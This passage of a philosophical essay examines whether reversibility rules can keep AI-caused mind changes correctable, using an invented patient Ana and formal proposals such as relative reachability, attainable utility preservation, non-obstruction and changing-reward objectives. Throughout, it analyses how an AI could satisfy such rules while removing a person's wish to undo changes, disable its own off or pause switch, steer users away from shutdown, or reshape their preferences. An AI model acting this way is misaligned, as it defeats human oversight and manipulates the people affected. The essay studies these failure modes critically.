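His example is a pair of friends, Weak-willed Willy and Resolute Regina. Every evening for a week, each can do one of three kinds of work or go out drinking. Both have resolved to work. Regina does what she resolves to do, while Willy usually gives in. The simplest version of the measure adds up the accessibility of all the options, which gives Regina a total of 4. If each of Willy's three work options has an accessibility of 0.5 (an invented figure), his total is 2.5, with drinking counted as 1. If his drinking friends then leave town, he loses the option of drinking with them, but without the temptation each work option might rise to 0.9. His total would then be 2.7, so he would be freer by this measure even though he has one fewer option.

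Cote extends this to depression. He describes a patient who can usually make herself go to work and see her friends, but who on some days can't get out of bed. Ending her depression would free her even if it added no options, because it would restore her control over the ones she had. This describes well what the cure does for Ana.

The measure doesn't work so well for the numbing. It begins from the intention, and the numbing stops the intention from forming. If Ana did intend to press the switch, nothing would tempt her away from it. Of the four steps on the way back, the measure covers roughly the working of the path and the final action, for which Ana has the same chances in both cases (1 and 0.8). The cases differ in her chances of noticing and minding a loss, which come earlier. If the numbing is complete, the accessibility isn't even defined:

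Pr(presses | intends) = Pr(presses and intends) / Pr(intends) = 0/0

Filling the gap by asking what she would do if she somehow did intend to press it repeats the conditional analysis, so Lehrer's objection applies again.

In another of Cote's examples, a mind-reading enemy blocks whatever a person intends to do. The measure rightly gives the victim very little freedom, since his intentions nearly always fail. But if the enemy instead kept the intentions from forming, the victim's score might not fall at all. An AI that left Ana's love for her daughter intact but removed her wish to go back whenever it began to form would be this second kind of enemy.

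Cote designed his measure not to depend on whether a person's options or desires are good. He admits the uncomfortable consequence that subliminal messages could make people freer if they implanted desires that helped them overcome weakness of will. By the same reasoning, an AI could raise Ana's overall score by making her more resolute while it numbed her.

### Unable to act and unable to bring oneself to act

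David Estlund (2011) defends something close to the conditional analysis in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*. He holds that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. A man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside might plead that he is too selfish to bring himself to do otherwise. Nobody would accept this excuse. He is able to take his rubbish home, and his selfishness explains only why he won't. Estlund uses this point to argue that a theory of justice is not necessarily wrong just because people are too selfish to live up to it.

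By Estlund's definition, Ana is able to press the switch even if the numbing is complete. But his reason for separating the two kinds of inability is much weaker in her case. If selfishness counted as inability, the selfish man could escape a duty by pointing to his own bad motives. In Ana's case, the question is whether the AI has kept to its rule, not whether she has neglected a duty. Calling her able would give the AI an excuse, even though it removed her motive. Estlund also allows that phobias and compulsions may differ from ordinary selfishness. Ana's lack of motive, which the AI caused with an electric current, is arguably closer to a phobia than to a character flaw.

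### Three conditions that "unwilling" blurs

To say that Ana is unwilling to go back may mean any of the following:

- She does not want to.
- She would want to if she had a good reason.
- She could not want to, whatever the reason.

We can conclude very little from the fact that she does not want to go back. She doesn't want to after either the cure or the numbing, and neither does the man who leaves his stimulator running because it controls his tremor. Apart from Peacocke's, none of the accounts discussed here implies that a person is unable to do something merely because she doesn't want to.

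The cured Ana still has technical reversibility, because she would want to go back if she had a good reason, as the kidney case shows. On an ordinary day she may find pressing the switch unthinkable because she loves her daughter, but the same love would move her to press it if her daughter needed her to.

After the complete numbing, no reason that comes from what Ana has lost could make her want to go back. The accounts differ on whether she is still able to press the switch in this case.

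| Account | Is she still able to press the switch? | Technical score |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis; Estlund | Yes, because she would succeed if she tried | 1 |
| Fara | Yes, because she is disposed to press it when she tries | 1 |
| Berlin | Yes, because the door is open | 1 |
| Cote | Yes, if we suppose that she somehow formed the intention | About 1 |
| Frankfurt | In one sense, as Luther was | 1 in that sense |
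| Fischer and Ravizza | Left open, though she lacks an important kind of control | Not settled |
| Smith; Vihvelin | No, unless the current only masks her responsiveness | 0 |
| Lehrer | No, because she cannot choose to | 0 |

On Lehrer's account, the complete numbing destroys technical reversibility itself, even though the switch still works perfectly. The same is true on Smith's and Vihvelin's accounts if she has really lost her responsiveness. These accounts seem to suit a reversibility constraint better than the others, because the constraint is meant to leave the person a way back that she can use. The conditional analysis is adequate for testing the switch, but it leaves out whether anything could lead her to try it.

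A constraint that used "able" in Lehrer's sense would forbid the complete numbing and permit the cure, but an AI could still easily get around it by leaving Ana a small chance of minding her loss. In the original numbing, she had a 2.5 percent chance of minding it if she noticed it. She could therefore come to want to go back, so Lehrer's objection doesn't apply and her technical score is still 1.

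## Is it enough for the AI to keep the way back open?

The simplest reversibility constraint would protect only technical reversibility. It would be satisfied as long as Ana's switch worked, whether or not she ever wanted to press it.

Such a path-only rule has real advantages. An inspector can check it from outside, because he can press the switch and see what happens without knowing what Ana wants. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, state the matching requirement for an AI with a shutdown button, which they call obedience:

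P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

H = 0 means the human requests a shutdown, and S = 0 means the AI shuts down. The "do" means we set the request ourselves, whatever the human would have done. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, which requires only that the AI never ignore a request someone actually makes. An AI that had numbed Ana could satisfy the weaker version with a broken switch, since she would never press it. The inspector should therefore try the switch as well as count complaints.

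A path-only rule also requires no theory of which desires are really a person's own. It applies equally to a recovery, a religious conversion and a numbing, and it leaves the decision to go back with the person. An AI that had to look after Ana's wishes would have a reason to try to change them. Carey and Everitt accept that an AI required to keep its user watchful might manipulate her to make her so.

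The rule would also limit the damage if the AI's designers had given it the wrong goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a badly specified goal. The designers can correct the goal the same day, but the equipment stays broken. The paper treats goal design as a game with several rounds, in which designers set a goal, watch what happens and revise it. This works only if early mistakes leave later success possible. If the designers of a mood-raising AI realized after a year that they had forgotten to mention love for one's children, a working switch would mean they had not yet done permanent harm.

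### Keeping earlier states within reach

Researchers have proposed several formulas that would make an AI keep paths or abilities intact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount that makes slow routes count for less. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever getting there, so it closely resembles the technical score without a time limit. They then compare s, the state the agent has brought about, with s′, the state that would have come about if it had done nothing:

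d(s; s′) = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The measure d is relative reachability, the average loss of access to other states. The agent receives its reward for the task minus a multiple of d. A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can get back to s′. But that penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. With the average, each further broken vase adds to the penalty because it puts more states out of reach.

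Suppose the state description includes Ana's mood and what she cares about, and s′ is her baseline. One press of the switch takes her from the numb state back to the baseline, and from there she can reach everything she could have reached before. So no value of R can fall by more than 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, the penalty for numbing her is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the designers left Ana's mind out of the description, the penalty would be 0.

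In this formula, π is the AI's policy, so the maximum is taken over what the AI could do, not what Ana could do. An AI that kept the only remote control for itself would score just as well, so the formula is a weaker requirement than technical reversibility.

The designers could instead treat Ana as part of the AI's environment. Suppose that only she can press the switch, that the AI can't persuade her to, and that she has the same 0.1 percent chance of pressing it each year as before. With γ at 0.99 a year,

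R(numb state; baseline) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The numbing now looks serious, because access to the baseline has fallen from 1 to 0.09. But the cured Ana has the same 0.1 percent chance, so the figure for the cure is also 0.09. By putting her actual behaviour into the model, the designers have switched from measuring technical reversibility to measuring practical reversibility, but both measures give the numbing and the cure the same score.

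The penalty can also cause problems if the designers compare the present with the wrong state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test games, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When they used the starting state for comparison, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer could not have un-eaten it. An AI with the same penalty might stop Ana from recovering on her own or outgrowing an old ambition.

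Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted has a different flaw. An agent rewarded for saving a vase before it falls off a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase broke in the world where the agent did nothing. An AI could similarly relieve Ana's depression, take the credit and then let the depression return.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing, at each step, the state after the agent's action with the state that would have followed if it had done nothing at that step only. They also project both states forward, so that they count an action's delayed effects when the agent takes it. This would matter for brain stimulation that is harmless in its first month and irreversible in its fifth year.

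Even this comparison can discourage an AI from stopping harm it has set in motion. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan describes an example from later work by Krakovna. An agent opens a door, and the wind will wreck the room unless the agent closes it again. Once the door is open, the room will be wrecked if the agent does nothing, so closing the door counts as interference. Similarly, an AI that had begun to numb Ana gradually might be penalized for starting but would have no reason to stop.

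### Keeping the AI's abilities or the person's

In attainable utility preservation, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replace access to states with the ability to achieve goals. Besides its task, the agent gets a set of extra goals, and it pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best, and ∅ is doing nothing. The extra goals can be random. Abilities tend to go together, so an agent that stays able to do many arbitrary things will probably stay able to do what its designers really wanted. In small grid games, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals could be enough to prevent side effects. But the version that looked only one step ahead still disabled its own off switch. If it had waited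 a step, it could still have disabled the switch then, so its abilities were almost the same either way and the penalty was small.

This is a very strong way to protect technical reversibility when the main danger is a mistaken goal. It does little to prevent the numbing, because Q measures the AI's abilities and numbing Ana doesn't reduce them. If she would otherwise have switched the AI off, numbing her would increase its abilities, and the AI would be penalised because the penalty covers gains as well as losses. If she would never have interfered, there would be no penalty for numbing her.

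On AXRP, Filan put a similar objection to Turner. A broken vase seems bad because its owner can't put it on the table any more, not because the robot has lost options. Turner agreed that the reason for measuring the robot's abilities is largely convenience, since designers know what actions a robot can take but find a human's hard to specify. He added that if the human can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how badly things can go for the human's goals. In Ana's case that limit depends on her correcting the AI, and the numbing has left her with no interest in doing so.

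Turner's later idea of non-obstruction is about the person's abilities. Carey and Everitt treat it as a formal account of human control. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

V_P(pol(P), AI on) ≥ V_P(pol(P), AI off)

Here pol(P) is the policy the person would follow if P were her goal, and V_P is how well P would then turn out. In other words, switching the AI on doesn't make her less able to achieve any of the goals.

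Let P be the goal "to be moved by my daughter". If pol(P) describes what Ana would do with that goal, she presses the switch and achieves it within a minute, so the comparison shows no obstruction from the numbing. But the comparison assumes she has the goal, which the numbing took away.

Turner's account of manipulation points the other way. If an AI helps someone choose shoes, and she ends up with blue ones whatever she preferred to begin with, it has probably manipulated her. Suppose we give Ana the goal before the AI acts, and let pol(P) follow what she would really do from then on. She ends up numb whatever she wanted at the start, so the AI has obstructed her. But the cure would also obstruct an Ana whose goal was to stay as she was. On this reading, non-obstruction separates the numbing from the cure only if the set of goals includes "to love my daughter" and leaves out "to remain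 depressed". Somebody must therefore decide which goals count, which a path-only rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Critics have objected that non-obstruction depends heavily on pol, which has to define how a person would behave for every goal she might have. They also worry about a pol in which people are too skilled. If people in it always pursue their goals well, an AI can satisfy the definition with arrangements that turn out very well for anyone who makes the right moves and disastrously for everyone else. The numb Ana's switch is one such arrangement.

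Turner answers that he means non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want an AI they can correct, not as a rule for the AI to follow. That seems a fair defence of the concept. But a reversibility constraint has to be a rule, and whoever writes it has to specify pol.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have gone further and proposed that an AI should aim at human power itself. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many possible goals she could attain, and how reliably. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a measure of the same form from a list of axioms:

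I(s) = log₂ Σ over goals g of C_g(s)^ζ

C_g(s) is the probability, discounted for delay, that a person attains goal g from state s if she acts as someone with that goal would. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than unlikely ones, and the suggested value is 2. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power.

The AI doesn't try to learn what anyone wants, because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't show clearly what those goals are. In the 2025 experiment, a robot shared a small grid world with a human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. An AI with only this objective would gain nothing by making Ana easy to please.

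But an AI that promotes wellbeing has another objective, and might use power only as a constraint, for example by never letting a person's score fall. Suppose Ana has eight possible goals, such as changing jobs, moving to the coast or taking her daughter on holiday. While she is depressed, she would attain any one of them with probability 0.5 if it were her goal:

log₂(8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit

After either change she has more energy, so the probability rises to 0.9:

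log₂(8 × 0.9²) ≈ 2.7 bits

The numbing passes easily and scores as well as the cure. The calculation measures what Ana would achieve if she wanted to take her daughter on holiday, so the score is the same even though the numb Ana will never want to.

We could count only the goals Ana might still come to have. If four of the eight concern her daughter or her work, the numb Ana's score falls to log₂(4 × 0.9²), or about 1.7 bits, while the cured Ana's stays at 2.7. This is the first formal measure to favour the cure without ruling out unwelcome goals in advance. But 1.7 is still more than the 1 bit she had when she was depressed, so a rule against lowering her power would still permit the numbing. Counting only these goals also conflicts with Heitzig and Potham's axioms, which require the possible goals to cover every state of the world.

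The 2025 model could also represent the numbing as a limit on Ana's deliberation. It treats a person as acting partly from habit and partly from imperfect deliberation, and a number β sets how reliably her deliberation picks actions that serve a given goal. β can differ between states and between goals. Designers could set it near zero for the numb Ana's goals about her daughter, which would mean that her deliberation served those goals no better than chance. But they would first have to decide that indifference to one's daughter is a limitation and not just a new outlook, so the formula's result would again depend on a judgement already built into the model of human behaviour.

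Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might manipulate people by giving them false beliefs about how others will behave, in situations where true beliefs would leave everyone less able to attain their goals. They are not sure that this is undesirable, because it would happen only when it increased people's power overall. As a possible remedy, they suggest penalizing the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and how the robot expects them to behave. The penalty would not apply to the numbing, because Ana's beliefs about other people can all be true.

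In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the robot usually lets people pause it, but it may disable the pause button if people have much more power with its help than without it. By the same reasoning, a power-seeking AI of this benevolent kind might even take away Ana's off switch, because pressing it would lower her score from 2.7 bits to 1.

### A cheap way to keep the result

An AI that keeps Ana's switch working but removes her wish to press it can still score well on any of these measures. This is a serious objection to a rule that only requires the AI to keep the way back open, because the AI may have a strong incentive to remove that wish.

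The man whose treatment for anxiety dulled his enjoyment of music had about a 48 percent chance of going back within ten years. Suppose the AI earns 5 points for each year he stays treated, and his chance of going back is the same every year. It can expect about 38 points out of a possible 50. If it also blunts his interest in music, so that he is only a tenth as likely to mind the loss, it can expect about 49. Disabling the switch would earn the full 50, but the rule forbids that. The AI can therefore follow the rule exactly and still get nearly everything it would have gained by breaking it.

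This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train the AI on records of earlier treatments and count a treatment as a success if the patient kept it. Treatments that weaken the wish to stop will have a higher success rate than equally pleasant treatments that don't, so the AI will learn to favor them.

Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. When she tells it to stop, it could open a new window and carry on. It could also steer the conversation so that she never tells it to stop. Obedience rules out the new window but not the steering. They prove that an obedient AI will do its user no harm on balance if two further conditions hold. The user must be vigilant, meaning she requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the AI continue would be worse than stopping it. The AI must be cautious, meaning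 that shutting it down never leaves her below an acceptable level, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Whether the numb Ana is vigilant depends on whose values define "worse". Nothing is going wrong by her present values, so she is vigilant even though she never touches the switch, but by her earlier values she should have pressed it. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that their three conditions leave an AI free to influence a person's mood and preferences, as long as it also does enough good. In their example, it cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

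A defender of the path-only rule might say that no single rule has to do everything, since a ban on manipulation could deal with the numbing and the switch could deal with honest mistakes. This is sensible, but accepting it means admitting that keeping the way back open is not enough. The ban on manipulation would also have to specify which changes of desire are acceptable. And the switch may not fix every honest mistake, because some mistakes remove the wish to undo them. If the designers forgot to mention love for one's children, and the AI numbed Ana by accident, she could use the switch to correct their error only if she still saw it as one.

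### The exit from the experience machine

Robert Nozick described a similar exit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank, so that she thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, and when they end she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know she is there.

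Nozick thought we would have good reason not to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it. He introduced the library and the breaks for people who worried about missing out on good experiences. They don't answer his own objection, since someone who doesn't want to spend her life in a tank is unlikely to be reassured by the chance to reconsider every two years.

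The exit is a better safeguard than Ana's switch in some ways. The user comes out on schedule, whether or not she wants to leave. Once she is out, she knows where she has been, and she can stay out just by declining the next programme. If the tank hasn't changed her desires, she also makes that choice while still caring about everything she cared about before. Ana's care for her daughter, by contrast, returns only after she presses the switch.

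But the user may not mind having been away. She has just had two marvellous years, and outside she finds a neglected flat and friends who have stopped calling. Nozick doesn't suppose that the machine alters anyone's desires, but an AI that chose the programmes in order to keep its customers would have a reason to alter them. If two years inside left her interested only in more programmes, she would spend her ten minutes outside choosing the next ones, and the chance to leave every two years would not protect her.

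### A cheaper switch, reminders and a path that does not decay

Supporters of a path-only rule could try to improve the path without making demands about what people want. They might require the AI to make the switch easier to use, regularly remind people what they have changed, and guarantee that the path won't decay from disuse. Each of these measures helps with a different step on the way back.

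A person who wants to return is more likely to act if the switch is easier to use. A button at home, for example, would spare the anxious man his months of appointments. But a switch can be too easy to use. If a cured Ana leaned on the button by accident, she would be depressed within a minute. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot that serves a person who errs one time in ten does best to ask for a single confirmation before it obeys.

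The number of switches matters too. An AI that made two hundred small alterations could supply two hundred switches, and each would work. Heitzig and Potham's measure has an advantage over simple reachability here, because it allows for people's difficulty in choosing well from a long menu. They calculate that the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

which comes to about six if β and ζ are both 2. A person with two hundred switches might be less able to undo any particular change than a person with six.

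Reminders could help the anxious man notice his loss, but they would do less for Ana, who is numb. If a message told her that she used to read to her daughter every night, she would agree that she did, but how she felt about it would depend on what the numbing had left her able to feel.

By guaranteeing that the way back won't decay, the AI protects the chance that undoing the change would work. Part of this is maintenance, such as replacing batteries and keeping clinicians trained. The AI would also have to detect any lasting adaptation of the brain early enough to warn the person while she could still go back.

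The life Ana would return to can also deteriorate. After ten years, her daughter will have grown up and her employer will have replaced her. Carey and Everitt's condition of caution suggests that an AI should not let the return become unbearable, but no AI can keep Ana's daughter six years old. An honest guarantee would cover the state of Ana's brain for a stated number of years and promise much less about the world she came back to.

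The figures invented earlier for the anxious man and the numb Ana illustrate how much these repairs could achieve. Suppose each repair is perfect and raises the chance for its own step to 1.

| Repair | Step it helps | Anxious man's chance of going back within ten years | Numb Ana's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48% | 1% |
| Guarantee against decay | The path works | 50% | 1% |
| Reminders | Noticing a loss | 60% | 2% |
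| Cheaper switch | Acting | 68% | 1.25% |
| All three | All except minding | 90% | 2.5% |

The three repairs nearly double the anxious man's chance of going back, and the remaining 10 percent is the chance that he notices the loss and doesn't mind it. A path-only rule with all three would be good for people like him, whose treatment hasn't impaired their judgement of it.

Even perfect repairs leave Ana only a 2.5 percent chance of undoing the change, which is her chance of minding. If the numbing were complete, the chance would be 0, however good the switch or frequent the reminders. The repairs also don't distinguish her from the cured Ana. An easier switch would raise the cured Ana's chance from 1 to 1.25 percent, and reminders would add little because she has hardly any loss to notice.

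The table leaves out one side effect of the guarantee. The only way to find out whether Ana's brain has adapted to the current is to turn it off in Ana herself. During the test, she would care about her daughter again, and she might refuse to have the current turned back on. So a rule requiring such tests would give her some chance of minding the change, although its purpose was only to check that the change could be undone. But the AI could run the tests while she was asleep and still comply with the rule.

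## Should the AI have to keep the wish to go back alive?

A better switch, reminders and a guarantee against decay can't make the numb Ana care about what she has lost, so people might understandably want a rule that also protects whether she cares. The simplest rule would be that no change may remove the wish to reverse it.

Taken literally, this rule would forbid a successful treatment for severe depression, because a woman who has recovered doesn't wish to have it back. Suppose the rule requires a practical score of at least 50 percent over ten years. After her cure, Ana scores 1 percent and fails. The anxious man scores 48 percent and also fails, but with an easier switch he scores 68 percent and passes. The rule would therefore accept a treatment that two thirds of patients give up, while rejecting one that patients are glad of.

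An AI could also satisfy the rule by leaving people dissatisfied. Suppose it cures Ana's depression but gives her a constant ringing in the ears, which raises her chance of pressing the switch from 0.1 to 7 percent a year. Over ten years, the chance that she presses it is

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

so the AI now complies, having made a good treatment worse. About half of all patients in Ana's position would also end up depressed again.

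If the rule doesn't specify how strong the wish must be, the AI can implant a token one. Every Sunday evening, the numb Ana might feel a faint desire to press the switch but never act on it. If the rule demands a wish strong enough to act on, the AI can implant a craving. This would happen to help the numb Ana, who would press the switch and get her old cares back, but it would end the cured Ana's recovery.

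A better rule would allow the cure and forbid the numbing. One way to write it is to make the change depend on the approval of Ana as she was, Ana as she is now, or Ana as she would be after thinking it over with full information.

### The earlier self

Before the numbing, Ana would have said she wanted it reversed, and before the cure she would have said she wanted to be well. A rule that followed her earlier wishes would give the right answer in both cases, leaving aside who would speak for her once she has changed.

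The rule gives the wrong answer when an illness has shaped the patient's earlier wishes. Ruth, another invented patient, has had severe anorexia since she was thirteen and now values being thin above her health, her friends and her work. If an AI treated her, she would recover and be glad. But by her current values, she would want to lose all the weight she had regained, so the rule would forbid the treatment.

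Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this kind of problem. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function that scores every step. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), adds the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world:

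T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action and T is the probability of what comes next. The same step can now get a high score from the person she was and a low score from the person she becomes, so the designer has to decide whose scores the AI should maximize. If only the first θ counts, the result is an objective that Carroll and colleagues call initial reward:

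max over π of E[Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

They illustrate it with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The developers first learn what Charlie likes and then train the chatbot to maximize it. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Asking him again periodically may not help, because he may repeat the preferences that the chatbot has reinforced.

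Following the earlier self doesn't even guarantee that the AI will leave a person's desires alone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it after he comes to hate it.

### The present self

Asking Ana what she thinks now avoids Ruth's difficulty, because the recovered Ruth endorses her recovery. Unfortunately, the numb Ana also endorses the numbing.

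In a DR-MDP, the nearest equivalent is real-time reward, which scores each step by what the person wants at that step. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems built to maximize clicks come close to this. They imagine a user, Bob, who at first would hate to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses the AI 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who awards 100 points for each one that follows. If the AI plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

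Another objective, final reward, scores everything by the person's last cognitive state. That gives the AI even more freedom, since the earlier Bob's objections no longer lower its score. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, because people rate an answer after it has already affected them.

People can adopt a view because an AI argued for it and still hold it some time later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared people a chatbot had steered towards stricter moral judgements, people it had steered towards more lenient ones, and a control group. The participants rated how immoral various acts were and how much punishment they deserved, and the shifts persisted after 14 days. Two weeks is a short time, and changing how someone rates an act is a much smaller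 change than changing their character. But if someone had asked the steered participants about the acts on day 14, their answers would have reflected their new values.

Researchers who look for harmful influence in real conversations can often rely on little except what the user says afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, sets out criteria for telling a distortion of someone's values from legitimate development. A new position counts as development if it fits the user's deeper commitments. It counts as a distortion only if the user regrets it or feels uncomfortable about it, and connects that feeling with what the AI said. "I've been questioning my values lately" is not enough. Under these criteria, a chatbot isn't blamed for every change of mind, but the numbing wouldn't count as a distortion either, because Ana would never complain.

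### Ana and Ruth under eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Invented ratings show how an AI pursuing these objectives would treat Ana and Ruth. Suppose the AI can leave Ana alone, cure her or numb her, and that each version of Ana rates a year of each life as follows.

| Life | Ana before any change | Cured Ana | Numb Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3 | 2 | 3 |
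| Cured | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Numb | 0 | 0 | 9 |

While Ruth is ill, she rates a year of illness 6 and a year of recovery 2. Once she has recovered, she rates illness 1 and recovery 8. The AI plans for ten years, and neither woman would change without the AI. Applying the eight formulas to these ratings gives the following choices.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Ana | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person before the change | Cured | Left ill |
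| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Numbed | Treated |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Numbed | Treated |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | Cured | Left ill |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI | Cured | Left ill |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Left depressed | Left ill |
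| Privileged reward | Whichever version of her the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could exist, each with a veto | Cured | Left ill |

Over ten years, real-time reward favours the numbing over the cure by only 81 to 80. The formula rates each year by the preferences Ana had when that year began, so the earlier Ana gives the first year a 0 and the numb Ana gives each of the other nine a 9. Over eight years the cure would win by 64 to 63. Carroll and colleagues note that, in general, a longer planning horizon gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial loss. But a short horizon doesn't solve every case. In their clickbait example, clickbait pleases users at once but makes them trust the system less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always serve it.

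Only privileged reward can handle both women's cases correctly, and only if the designers have already decided that the cured Ana and the recovered Ruth are the ones to listen to.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, comes closest to a neutral solution. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if no version of the person would prefer that the AI had done nothing:

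EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward as θ scores it, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that cannot be improved for some version of the person without making it worse for another. The earlier Ana vetoes the numbing and nobody vetoes the cure, but the ill Ruth vetoes her own recovery. The person also has a veto in every cognitive state the AI could bring about, so if an AI could turn Ana into someone who treasured her depression, that merely possible Ana could veto the cure too. So the more ways an AI can alter people, the less this objective lets it do. Carroll and colleagues concede that doing nothing will often be the only policy that passes.

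If the cure isn't available, Ana's ratings have the same pattern as Ruth's. Each woman prefers no treatment beforehand and prefers the treatment she has had afterwards. Carroll and colleagues noticed, similarly, that the AI's influence on Bob can seem desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. A rule based only on what each woman prefers before and after treatment therefore can't recommend treating Ruth but not Ana.

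### Compromises between selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to this subject while deciding whether to adopt a child. In the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes his view that someone facing such a decision should not think of himself as a single unified person. He proposes that the chooser should combine the values of his past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. A simple version for Ana and Ruth would be

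value of a life = w × (earlier self's rating) + (1 − w) × (later self's rating)

where w is the weight of the earlier self. Treating Ruth is worth 2w + 8(1 − w), which beats leaving her ill (6) if w is below one third. Numbing Ana is worth 9(1 − w), which beats leaving her depressed (3) if w is below two thirds. Any weight that treats Ruth will therefore also numb Ana, unless a better treatment is on offer. If the cure is available, it wins whenever w is above one ninth. A designer could give Ruth's earlier self less weight than Ana's because her values came from an illness, but then the judgement about the illness would be settling the case.

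The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports two objections by L. A. Paul to Pettigrew's approach. The first is that it treats a person's future selves like other people, although such choices are hard because those selves are supposed to be her. The second is that it assumes different selves' ratings are comparable. The numb Ana's 9 and the cured Ana's 8 may not be on the same scale, and whether the numbing beats the cure under real-time reward depends on comparing them.

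Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, has a different solution. He considers someone who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. In his view, what it is prudent for this man to do depends on how he feels about a life while he is leading it, not on how he would have felt about a life he never led. That standard favours treating Ruth, who gives her recovered life 8 while living it and her illness only 6. With nothing added, it would also favour the numbing over the cure for Ana, by 9 to 8. However, Bykvist is asking what it is prudent for a person to choose, and an AI might need more justification than prudence to alter someone else.

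### Informed reflection

A well-informed version of the person would still need some set of values to reflect with, and both the earlier and the later Ana have drawbacks as judges. Imagining such a version may therefore not settle the matter, though people sometimes hope it could.

The earlier Ana may be unable to get the information. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative in two ways: they teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and they change people's core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first with durian, a fruit that some people love and others despise, and nobody else's description can tell you what it will be like for you.

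Ana may be luckier than most, since she presumably remembers being well. When Harman objected that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows a lot about being a parent, Paul replied that parenthood might not be transformative for that person. By the same reasoning, the cure might not be transformative for Ana. Ruth is worse off, because she has never been an adult without anorexia.

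Ruth might rely on the testimony of former patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa about a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it, and it seems reasonable to look. The argument is encouraging for Ruth, but it also applies to the numbing, since everyone who undergoes it reports being content. Those reports come from people whose standards the treatment has altered, so they can't show whether the alteration was good.

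If the later Ana does the reflecting, she has the opposite problem. She knows what the numb life is like, but she judges it with values that the numbing produced. Jon Elster raised a related worry about utilitarianism, the view that societies should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. In *Sour grapes* (1983), he recalls the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For a utilitarian, the fox loses nothing if he is denied the grapes, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for denying him the grapes. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

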